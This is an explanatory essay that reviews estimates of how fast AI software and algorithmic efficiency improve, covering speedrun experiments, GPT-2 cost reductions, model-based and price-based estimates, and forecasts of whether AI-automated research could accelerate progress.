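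Looking up repeated text lowers loss, but it probably helps a large model less, because a large model has already memorized more of its training text. It is also unlikely to help as much with reasoning as with quotations. The 400-fold total is therefore weak evidence of how much cheaper it has become to train a commercial model. Without the hints, the total is about 68-fold.

Some of the earlier gains carry over to larger models. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, written before the last two jumps, reports that the speedrun's improvements saved nearly as much on a model with 1.5 billion parameters as on the small one. None clearly gave larger gains at larger scale. Some were tricks that work only at one size, such as a finely tuned learning rate, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that certain changes are unlikely to scale. The post also finds that almost all of the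 time saved came from doing fewer operations. Running the same operations faster gave a speedup of only about 1.1 times, probably because the starting code was already well optimised.

The post estimates that efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. The same calculation with the October 2026 record gives about 2.4-fold a year in training time, so a single idea can greatly change the apparent rate.

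All of these sources have helped reduce the cost of recreating the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's original run in 2019 cost about $43,000. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reports beating the original model on a broad set of tests for about $73 in January 2026, with many of the latest improvements taken from the speedrun. That is a 600-fold reduction, or about 2.5-fold a year.

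An earlier recreation by Karpathy, in 2024, cost $672, so the gain can be split roughly into four factors. Cheaper hardware contributed a factor of about 10 by 2024, and better data and less repetition contributed about 3. *Measuring the dark energy of ai progress* attributes the leftover factor of about 2 to more efficient use of the chips. Changes since 2024 contributed another factor of about 9. On a log scale, no factor accounts for much more than a third of the gain. According to the post, the 2019 figures could be wrong by a factor of four, enough to erase the factor of 2 or make it several times larger.

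### Many small sources or a few large ones

The experiments support a mixture in which a few large sources provide most of the gain and small changes add to it slowly. The 74 speedrun records together gave a 3.2-fold gain, and six years of published model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The Transformer, better datasets and the n-gram table each gave a larger gain than either of these, at least on the measure where it did best. This is weaker support for the many-sources explanation than the solar panel data, in which no source accounted for more than about a fifth of the gain on a log scale.

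The number of sources depends on how finely one divides them. The Transformer combined its central idea, attention, which had been used in machine translation for about three years, with skip connections, which let information bypass a layer and came from earlier work on image recognition. "Better data" covers wider crawling, the removal of duplicates and several generations of filters. Listing every step separately would give many more sources, just as charge density in batteries combines 16 variables.

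But dividing the large sources of gain into smaller ones would not make them arrive more regularly. The Transformer's parts brought most of their benefit only after researchers combined them, and the speedrun's n-gram table depended little on the records just before it.

Large gains may also be hard to recognise in advance. An innovation whose benefit grows with compute can look ordinary in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an innovation could even hurt performance at small scale and still be worth using at large scale. If so, researchers need large training runs to discover the most valuable algorithms as well as to use them.

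## Estimates from released AI models

Experiments can isolate one change at a time, but they use far less compute than commercial models do. Researchers therefore estimate how fast software improves at full scale from models that companies have released. They need each model's training compute, release date and a measure of capability. Companies often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks (standard tests) become too easy within a few years, so the datasets are small.

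### Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed level

One method is to choose a level of capability and record the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. If that minimum was 10^24 FLOP last year and is 2 × 10^23 FLOP this year, software improved fivefold.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability falls depend heavily on which models happen to be near that level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then estimated the rate for ten overlapping bands of the scale. The compute needed fell 2-fold a year in two bands and 400-fold a year in another. The median was about 10-fold a year.

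Release dates can also distort these estimates. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. The gap more likely reflects a difference between the two companies than anything researchers learned in that month, since a fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244-million-fold a year.

The estimate also depends on the performance level chosen for comparison. An early model can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so better algorithms look unimportant. It might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard level, so algorithms seem to account for nearly all the improvement. In an earlier study of image recognition, Epoch AI found that this choice alone could change the estimate about tenfold.

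Aaron Scher applied this method to recent language models in 2025. The median gain across capability levels was 16-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but the estimate for one level was 30,000-fold. A weighted average of the same trends is about 60-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Fitting a formula to many models

The other method uses all the models at once, but it has to assume how compute, time and capability are related. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They took the scaling law for loss and added the passage of time:

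L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since the start of the data. The constants a and b determine how fast loss falls for models with the same number of parameters and training tokens. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

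That estimate covers only pretraining. For their main estimate, the 2025 team used the capability scale instead of loss, with a simpler formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimates of k come from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share algorithms and data. The average estimate was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds 0.39 points of capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

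Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives a 4-fold gain per year, and using k from Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation group METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Within two families of models, ten times as much compute multiplied the time horizon by only about 2.8. At that rate, compute would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to explain the trend by itself. It grew about 4-fold, which leaves a factor of roughly 3.5 a year for software.

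The table collects these estimates. Some of the ranges are confidence intervals, and others show the spread across bands or model families.

| Measure of capability and method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, formula with time (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Capability scale, formula with k from model families (2025) | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Capability scale, cheapest model in each band (2025) | 10× | 2× to 400× |
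| Time horizon, formula (2025) | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| Scher's benchmark index, cheapest model (2025) | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200× |

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed these studies and gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. His guess is higher than most of the formula-based estimates partly because it covers all of training, including reinforcement learning and other later stages. Ho called the evidence shoddy but thought such different approaches were unlikely to all point to rapid progress by coincidence.

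Policy documents give quite different estimates based on this literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold. The difference matters for rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The compute needed for a dangerous capability would take ten years to fall a thousandfold at 2-fold a year, but only about 20 months at 60-fold.

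### Why compute and software are hard to separate

Training compute and software improved over the same years, so a dataset of released models contains few cases where one changed without the other. Suppose compute grows 5-fold a year and capability rises by 0.55 points a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found for leading models. A k of 0.168 and a k of 0.12 fit this trend equally well. If k is 0.168, compute accounts for 0.27 of those points and software for 0.28, equivalent to a 5-fold gain in efficiency. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for 0.19 and software for 0.36, equivalent to a gain of about 20-fold.

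The capability data show the same problem. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line to all the models without including release dates, k was 0.22, and the estimate of software progress was only about 3-fold a year. That value of k is probably too high, because later models had both more compute and better software, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. When they included release dates, the implied k fell to about 0.12, and the estimate of software progress rose to 20-fold a year.

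These formulas also assume that better software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which conflicts with the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

### Differences between laboratories

Another assumption is that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this could distort the 2024 estimate. If laboratories with better methods also train on more data, the formula attributes too much of their good results to data and too little to software. If they train on less data, the error goes the other way. Both patterns are plausible, because a company with good engineers may also be good at collecting text, but one that is already ahead has less need for more of it.

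Whitfill estimates the size of the error using β, which measures how quickly loss falls as data grows. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The exponential rate at which software makes data go further is b/β, so using a β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, a gain of 3-fold a year would shrink to about 13% a year.

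Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for other reasons. The 2024 team attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, with true progress set at 45% a year. The method's estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and hidden software quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much the simulated laboratories differed.

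Comparing models within one family avoids much of this problem because they come from the same laboratory and use the same methods. But the 2025 estimate of k uses only three families of four models each, so it is noisier, though less biased.

### Compute that the estimates leave out

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can make software progress look faster than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the model it imitated, and took 3% as much compute to train. A researcher who counts only the small model's compute would record a roughly 33-fold gain. But training DistilBERT required BERT, so the total compute for the two was 103% of BERT's.

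An estimate of how soon others can match an existing model can reasonably leave out the larger model's compute, because that model has already been trained. Leaving it out makes less sense when estimating how fast the best models will improve, since distillation alone does not produce a model better than the best existing one.

Ho and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled. Including those models lowered the estimate slightly, from 6-fold to 5-fold a year. This suggests that distillation doesn't explain most of the measured progress, although companies often don't disclose whether they used it. Training on text written by larger models raises the same problem, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of this text they have used to train recent models.

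### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart. If software had improved 10-fold a year, it would have improved about a millionfold in that time. But both models are Transformers, and the differences between their designs don't seem large enough to explain that much improvement.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data accounts for much of the missing factor. Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" to mean everything that growth in compute doesn't explain, which includes improvements in data. Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better. Developers used to train mostly on unfiltered web pages, but they now use large amounts of text written or selected to teach particular skills, and they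 pay experts to write problems and worked solutions. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each have revenue of around $1 billion a year.

If Millidge is right, some of the measured progress may be narrower than it looks, because developers choose data that resembles benchmark tasks. Llama 2 may still answer questions about obscure old internet forums better than Qwen3, but no benchmark measures this.

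Millidge bases this argument on experience in the field rather than measurements, and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han did this and found a larger gain from data than from model design, though at small scale.

Better data is a more convincing explanation for some estimates than for others. The 2024 study measured loss on fixed collections of text. Carefully chosen training data doesn't help much with predicting ordinary text, so gains that grow with scale are a better explanation for that study's estimates. The 2025 estimates use benchmarks, where well-chosen data can help a great deal. Capabilities also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI considers easier to explain by better data than by scale.

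Millidge does not claim that algorithms have stopped mattering. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers was a major advance, but it needed both a training method and a large set of suitable problems. Dividing the credit between them is partly arbitrary, because neither would have achieved much alone.

### Five kinds of algorithmic progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and divides software progress into five categories:

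1. Improvements to the learning algorithm itself, such as network designs and optimisers. Byrnes guesses that these have raised efficiency by less than 10-fold since 2018, not counting the Transformer and the better balance of model size and data.
2. Methods that let a model work with much longer texts. These are probably very important, but Byrnes doesn't know how to put a number on them.
3. Optimisations for particular hardware, which keep chips busy or let them use smaller number formats. They might bring 20-fold over a careless first version, but they have a ceiling, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.
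4. Better data, including distillation.
5. Changes that aren't naturally measured as efficiency, such as reinforcement learning, image input and the use of tools.

Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, concludes that the learning algorithm has improved by only about 30% a year since the Transformer. That is far below both the rates in the table and the figure of about 4-fold a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in 2025. Over seven years, 4-fold a year would compound to about 16,000-fold.

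Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company adds chips to a training run, and delays in moving data between them cut utilisation from 60% to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%, making the run 1.5 times faster. An outsider comparing the new run with the original would see only more chips at the same utilisation, so counting both the extra chips and the 1.5-fold gain would overstate progress.

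Readers challenged several of these claims. One reader compared utilisation in large training runs from 2019 to 2025 and found that it stayed between 30% and 55%. Most optimisation at that scale has therefore offset the difficulty of using more chips instead of making each chip more productive. Byrnes accepted this and revised the essay. Another objection was that Amodei had described the current rate, not the rate over seven years.

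The same reader who compared utilisation listed many innovations in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of that team replied that the study was meant to explain progress only up to 2023. The reader also pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and took this as evidence of large algorithmic gains. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, so the advantage might come from data. Either way, the older model was more efficient, which supports Whitfill's point that release dates are a poor guide to the quality of a laboratory's software.

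Another reader argued that the fifth category does belong in a measure of efficiency, because if reinforcement learning lets a small model match a larger one trained without it, the compute saved should count like any other gain.

### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes tested the categories on the 600-fold fall in cost between OpenAI's 2019 training run for GPT-2 and Karpathy's 2026 recreation, a case where the total is known. Byrnes suggests that the fall might divide roughly as follows.

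| Source | Factor | Log share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% | General price trend |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% | Guess |
| Optimisations | 2.5× | 14% | Guess |
| Better data | 8× | 33% | Guess |
| Product | 600× | 100% | Reported costs |

Only the total comes from the two training runs, and it also depends on rental prices. The hardware factor assumes that compute per dollar rose by 30% a year for seven years, the general trend that Epoch AI has estimated, rather than comparing the actual chips. The other three factors have to multiply to 100 to match the total, but Byrnes had no measurements for dividing that 100 among them. One reason to give data a large share is that the tests cover reasoning and knowledge, and the new model learned from educational web pages while GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to.

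This division is sensitive to the estimate for data. The other breakdown of this case includes a guess that better text was worth only 2-fold to 4-fold. If data contributed 3-fold, algorithms and optimisations together would have to contribute 33-fold instead of 12.5-fold. The example therefore shows that a mix of moderate gains could explain the fall in cost, but not which gain was the largest.

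The combined 100-fold gain from software is better supported than the individual gains that make it up. Over seven years, it comes to about 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than every central estimate for larger models in the table. Software gains that grow with scale would produce this difference. Benchmark scores that reflect well-chosen data more than general ability could also contribute to it.

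### A large gain from reasoning models

Reasoning models brought a large gain in a short time. According to Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models improved results on tests of mathematics and graduate-level science about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this gain as being as big as the one from the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

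The tenfold figure includes only training compute, so part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use. The gain is also likely to be smaller on tasks where long reasoning doesn't help.

A single tenfold gain can dominate a short-run estimate. Spread over two years, it multiplies measured progress by about 3.2 a year, and progress then slows unless another gain replaces it. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reasoning models probably explain much of the acceleration, but not its start, since the trend changed several months before they appeared. The test used to detect such changes is also unreliable, as it found an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

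### Evidence from falling prices

The price of using AI provides evidence that doesn't depend on secret figures for training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of AI models from April 2024 to October 2025 and calculated what each model cost to run on a whole benchmark. The total cost matters because newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens. Among models with the best score for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

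Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits or hardware gets cheaper. To remove the effect of profits, the team looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold a year, which left a gain of about 3-fold a year.

That matches the 2024 estimate for training, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. Byrnes thinks that distillation explains most of the fall in prices, because small models get better as the large models they imitate improve. One reader objected that distillation should bring only a one-time gain. Byrnes replied that a better large model lets an even smaller model reach the same score, so the gain can continue as long as the largest models improve.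 If he is right, falling prices depend partly on growing training compute.

Prices also fell at different rates for different levels of performance. The cost of reaching the highest range of scores on a test of graduate-level science fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold a year. But the cost of running a typical new model on the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because developers used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer.

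The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is an average of four sources, with half the weight on this price evidence. It comes to 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Another of the sources is the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that doesn't grow with compute, which is only about 9% a year. The average is much lower than Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold, but it measures only how much more work the same computers can do on tasks that AI can already perform. Epoch AI's guess also includes the training methods that let models perform new tasks.

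Tadepalli also calculates how much of the growth in capability comes from software. On a log scale, software accounts for 46% of the growth (with a range from 31% to 71%) based on the estimate that Whitfill and colleagues derived from time horizons, and 52% based on the capability scale. Both figures suggest that software and compute have contributed about equally, but both rely on a few families of openly released models to isolate the effect of compute.

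## Forecasts of whether AI progress will slow

Shortages of chips, power or money will probably slow the growth of training compute within a few years. Whether AI progress slows too depends mostly on software, and most forecasts of software progress use the same simple model. In this model, better software lets AI do more of the research, which improves the software further. But people find the easiest improvements first, so each new gain takes more work. Progress speeds up if the supply of research grows faster than the work each gain requires, and slows if it grows more slowly.

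### Returns to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the model with an AI that can do everything an AI researcher does. At first the available computers can run one copy, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two copies.

Suppose the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18. Two copies need 3 months to write 6 papers, and four copies need 4.5 months to write 18. The number of copies doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes 3 papers and the third takes 4.5, the doublings take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Returns diminish in both cases, since every doubling takes more papers than the one before.

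Returns to research, or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Twice as many AI researchers share the work, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the factor is 1 and progress stays exponential. Each doubling is quicker than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days and that computing power stays fixed.

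| r | Research per doubling, relative to the last | First four doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7× | 30, 85, 240, 679 |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 30, 40, 54, 73 |
| 1 | 2× | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.2 | 1.8× | 30, 27, 24, 21 |
| 3 | 1.3× | 30, 19, 12, 7.5 |

If r stayed at 3, progress would become infinite within 81 days, which is impossible because r has to fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits. Even with an r of 0.7, where progress slows over time, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months.

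Most technologies are well below the threshold. The typical experience curve, which uses production as its measure of effort, has an exponent of about 0.3 on the same scale. Computing hardware is far above the threshold. Forethought estimates that computing power per dollar has doubled five to seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though it thinks these figures may be somewhat too high.

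### Estimates close to the threshold

Researchers can estimate r while people still do most of the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought started from Epoch AI's estimates of r, which were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought also made a rougher estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, based on the median algorithm improving by 28% a year while the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%.

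Forethought then raised its estimate to between 1 and 4 for two reasons, each accounting for up to a factor of two. Gains from later stages of training multiply with gains in pretraining, and measures of efficiency miss new abilities. But researchers had made the past gains while computing power was growing, so Forethought lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a future with fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to move most of the measured values across the threshold.

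Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It estimates about a 50% chance that software alone would bring accelerating progress.

More recent estimates of r are also close to 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that software efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. Tadepalli compares efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year with staff growth of about 2.4-fold and estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

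Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that some existing estimates of r assume software progress of only 3-fold a year. These estimates would roughly double at Ho's best guess of 10-fold, so the wide uncertainty about software progress makes r uncertain too. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress would accelerate, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

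Using a single r also means treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. By that logic, Tadepalli notes, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to both become cheaper to run, so that more copies can work, and take over more kinds of tasks, so that people don't become the bottleneck.

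AI seems to be taking over tasks fast enough. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The efficiency gains are more likely to fall short. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

### Replacing compute with researchers

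AI research takes experiments as well as thought, so a vast number of AI researchers could end up waiting for computers. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the exponent in the formula that combines research labour, L, and computing power, K. With equal weights and K fixed at today's level, research output is

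(½L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

| σ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 8.3× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | no limit |

A thousandfold rise in research labour at most doubles output if the elasticity is 0.5, but raises it about 32-fold if the elasticity is 1. The economic estimates of ρ that run from −1.2 to −0.15 correspond to elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87. At any elasticity in that range, output has a limit, however much research labour grows.

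Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and compute in AI research. They collected wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should use much more compute per employee. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

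Researchers may need experiments that are nearly as large as the best current models, and those experiments get bigger every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore changed one assumption and measured research compute as the number of such experiments a company could run. Their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

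The results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the scale of the best models became more expensive. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they were replacing staff with compute if compute was getting cheaper, or that they couldn't do without experiments if those were getting more expensive.

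The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They wanted to measure the effect of the number of large experiments, but this assumption makes that number the same every year. The assumed ratio also seems far too low, at least for OpenAI. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs at 10%.

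The difference between the two estimates matters a lot. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible because even a fixed number of human researchers could then make progress accelerate without limit.

Forethought expects AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of compute. They could design experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, and run small experiments whose results predict those of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

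Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on σ inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly vary how much staff and compute each research team gets. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Gains that need larger training runs

Even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted, they might still need larger training runs to benefit from the results. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, most of the efficiency gain came from two changes whose value grows with training compute. Ho argues that forecasts therefore overstate r if they credit all past software progress to research effort.

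Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, so capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, but raising T to 100 increases it to 10,000 because too little compute was limiting the existing algorithms.

The real effect is probably weaker, but Forethought concedes that it could determine whether an explosion occurs. If holding training compute constant halved the pace of algorithmic improvement, r would also halve, from the central estimate of 1.2 to 0.6, and each doubling would take 59% longer than the last. Forethought considers it very plausible that this would prevent an explosion.

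One reply to this argument is that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they could look for methods that make better use of the compute they had, as university groups already do. The nanoGPT speedrun gives this some support. Even without the n-gram hints, entrants made training dozens of times faster on the same hardware, although some of that gain may not carry over to large models.

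AI agents have so far run into diminishing returns faster than people at this kind of work. METR had agents look for ways to speed up nanoGPT training, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Each 1% of extra speed from human work cost about $2,500, and the returns diminished much more slowly.

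Better data may also depend less on scale. Ho suggests that AI might accelerate its own progress just by building better problems for reinforcement learning. He accepts that undiscovered methods could bring large gains without more compute, but doubts that they are easy to find, since researchers would probably have found easy ones already. Overall, he leans towards thinking that compute bottlenecks are strong, but still gives roughly a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

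Training time, currently about three months per model, is a weaker constraint. If software became 30 times more efficient, a developer could train the next model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

### Shortages of data

In its 2026 analysis of data bottlenecks, Forethought considers the quantity of data the least worrying of them. Software progress reduces the amount of data needed to reach a given ability, and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment.

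Data quality is a harder problem. Developers now rely heavily on experts for training data. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for AI to learn from. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have no better human work to copy. It would have to produce better examples itself, by thinking longer about each problem or by attempting problems with checkable answers.

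New methods would also have no literature for AI to learn from. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of papers, tutorials and programs about it. An AI that invented a replacement would have to write all such material itself, and current AI learns poorly from a few examples. Until it could learn more efficiently, it might do worse research with its new methods than with the old ones.

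Forethought argues that these handicaps would make every step longer by about the same proportion. If r is 1.2, doublings of 30, 27 and 24 days might become 45, 40 and 36 days, but each would still be shorter than the last. This depends on the handicap staying roughly constant, because each doubling is only 11% shorter than the one before. If the handicap grew by more than about 12% at each step, the doublings would get longer instead.

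Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of a software explosion, but it thinks these shortages could significantly delay the start, because AI first has to learn all the tasks involved in AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but there are few records of how good researchers choose what to work on.

### The distance to physical limits

How long an acceleration could last depends on how much room for improvement is left. Forethought bases its estimate of 12 orders of magnitude for software on a comparison with the brain. If training an AI that matches top human experts takes 10^29 FLOP, and a person's learning is equivalent to about 10^24, then matching the brain's efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. Forethought guesses that software could improve by another seven.

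Forethought estimates that even a twelve-order-of-magnitude gain in efficiency, or about 40 doublings, would bring only about four jumps in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Forethought also considers a scenario in which rapid software progress slows after a gain of only three orders of magnitude.

Hardware could then take over as the main source of gains. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by six orders of magnitude, but only about two of these are possible with current kinds of chips. It gives a chance of about 65% that AI designing better chips would sustain an acceleration, though companies would need many months to put each new design into production. For AI and robots that build chip factories, the chance is about 80%. Doubling the number of robots that can build more robots doubles their output, so any improvement in the robots takes the process above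 the threshold. However, this would start slowly because new factories take years to build.

Forethought puts the chance of an eventual acceleration from all three processes combined at about 90%, leaving aside regulation and conflict. Progress could therefore still accelerate later even if r for software is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI companies can use their growing revenue to buy more compute and data, which forecasts based on software alone omit.

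### The recent record

So far, AI progress has sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the older trend. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

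*METR time horizons now 10x year* reported the faster trend earlier and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute. By November 2026, the overall trend showed no sign of slowing.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did so by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counts $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

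This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of an imminent slowdown, but it is weak evidence about returns to research. Forecasters may have underestimated how fast companies would increase their spending and compute, rather than how much progress each unit of effort would bring.

### Faster progress with diminishing returns

METR also looked for the causes of the acceleration in Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of test results, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

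METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, progress without AI's help would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before the acceleration.

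Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most useful out of the public report, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that it may exaggerate the real improvement.

Progress can speed up while returns continue to diminish. Suppose r is 1, so software efficiency grows in proportion to cumulative research effort, and both grow threefold a year. If AI tools raise the growth of cumulative effort to ninefold a year, efficiency also grows ninefold a year and doubles twice as often. But r is still 1, and each doubling still takes twice as much research as the last.

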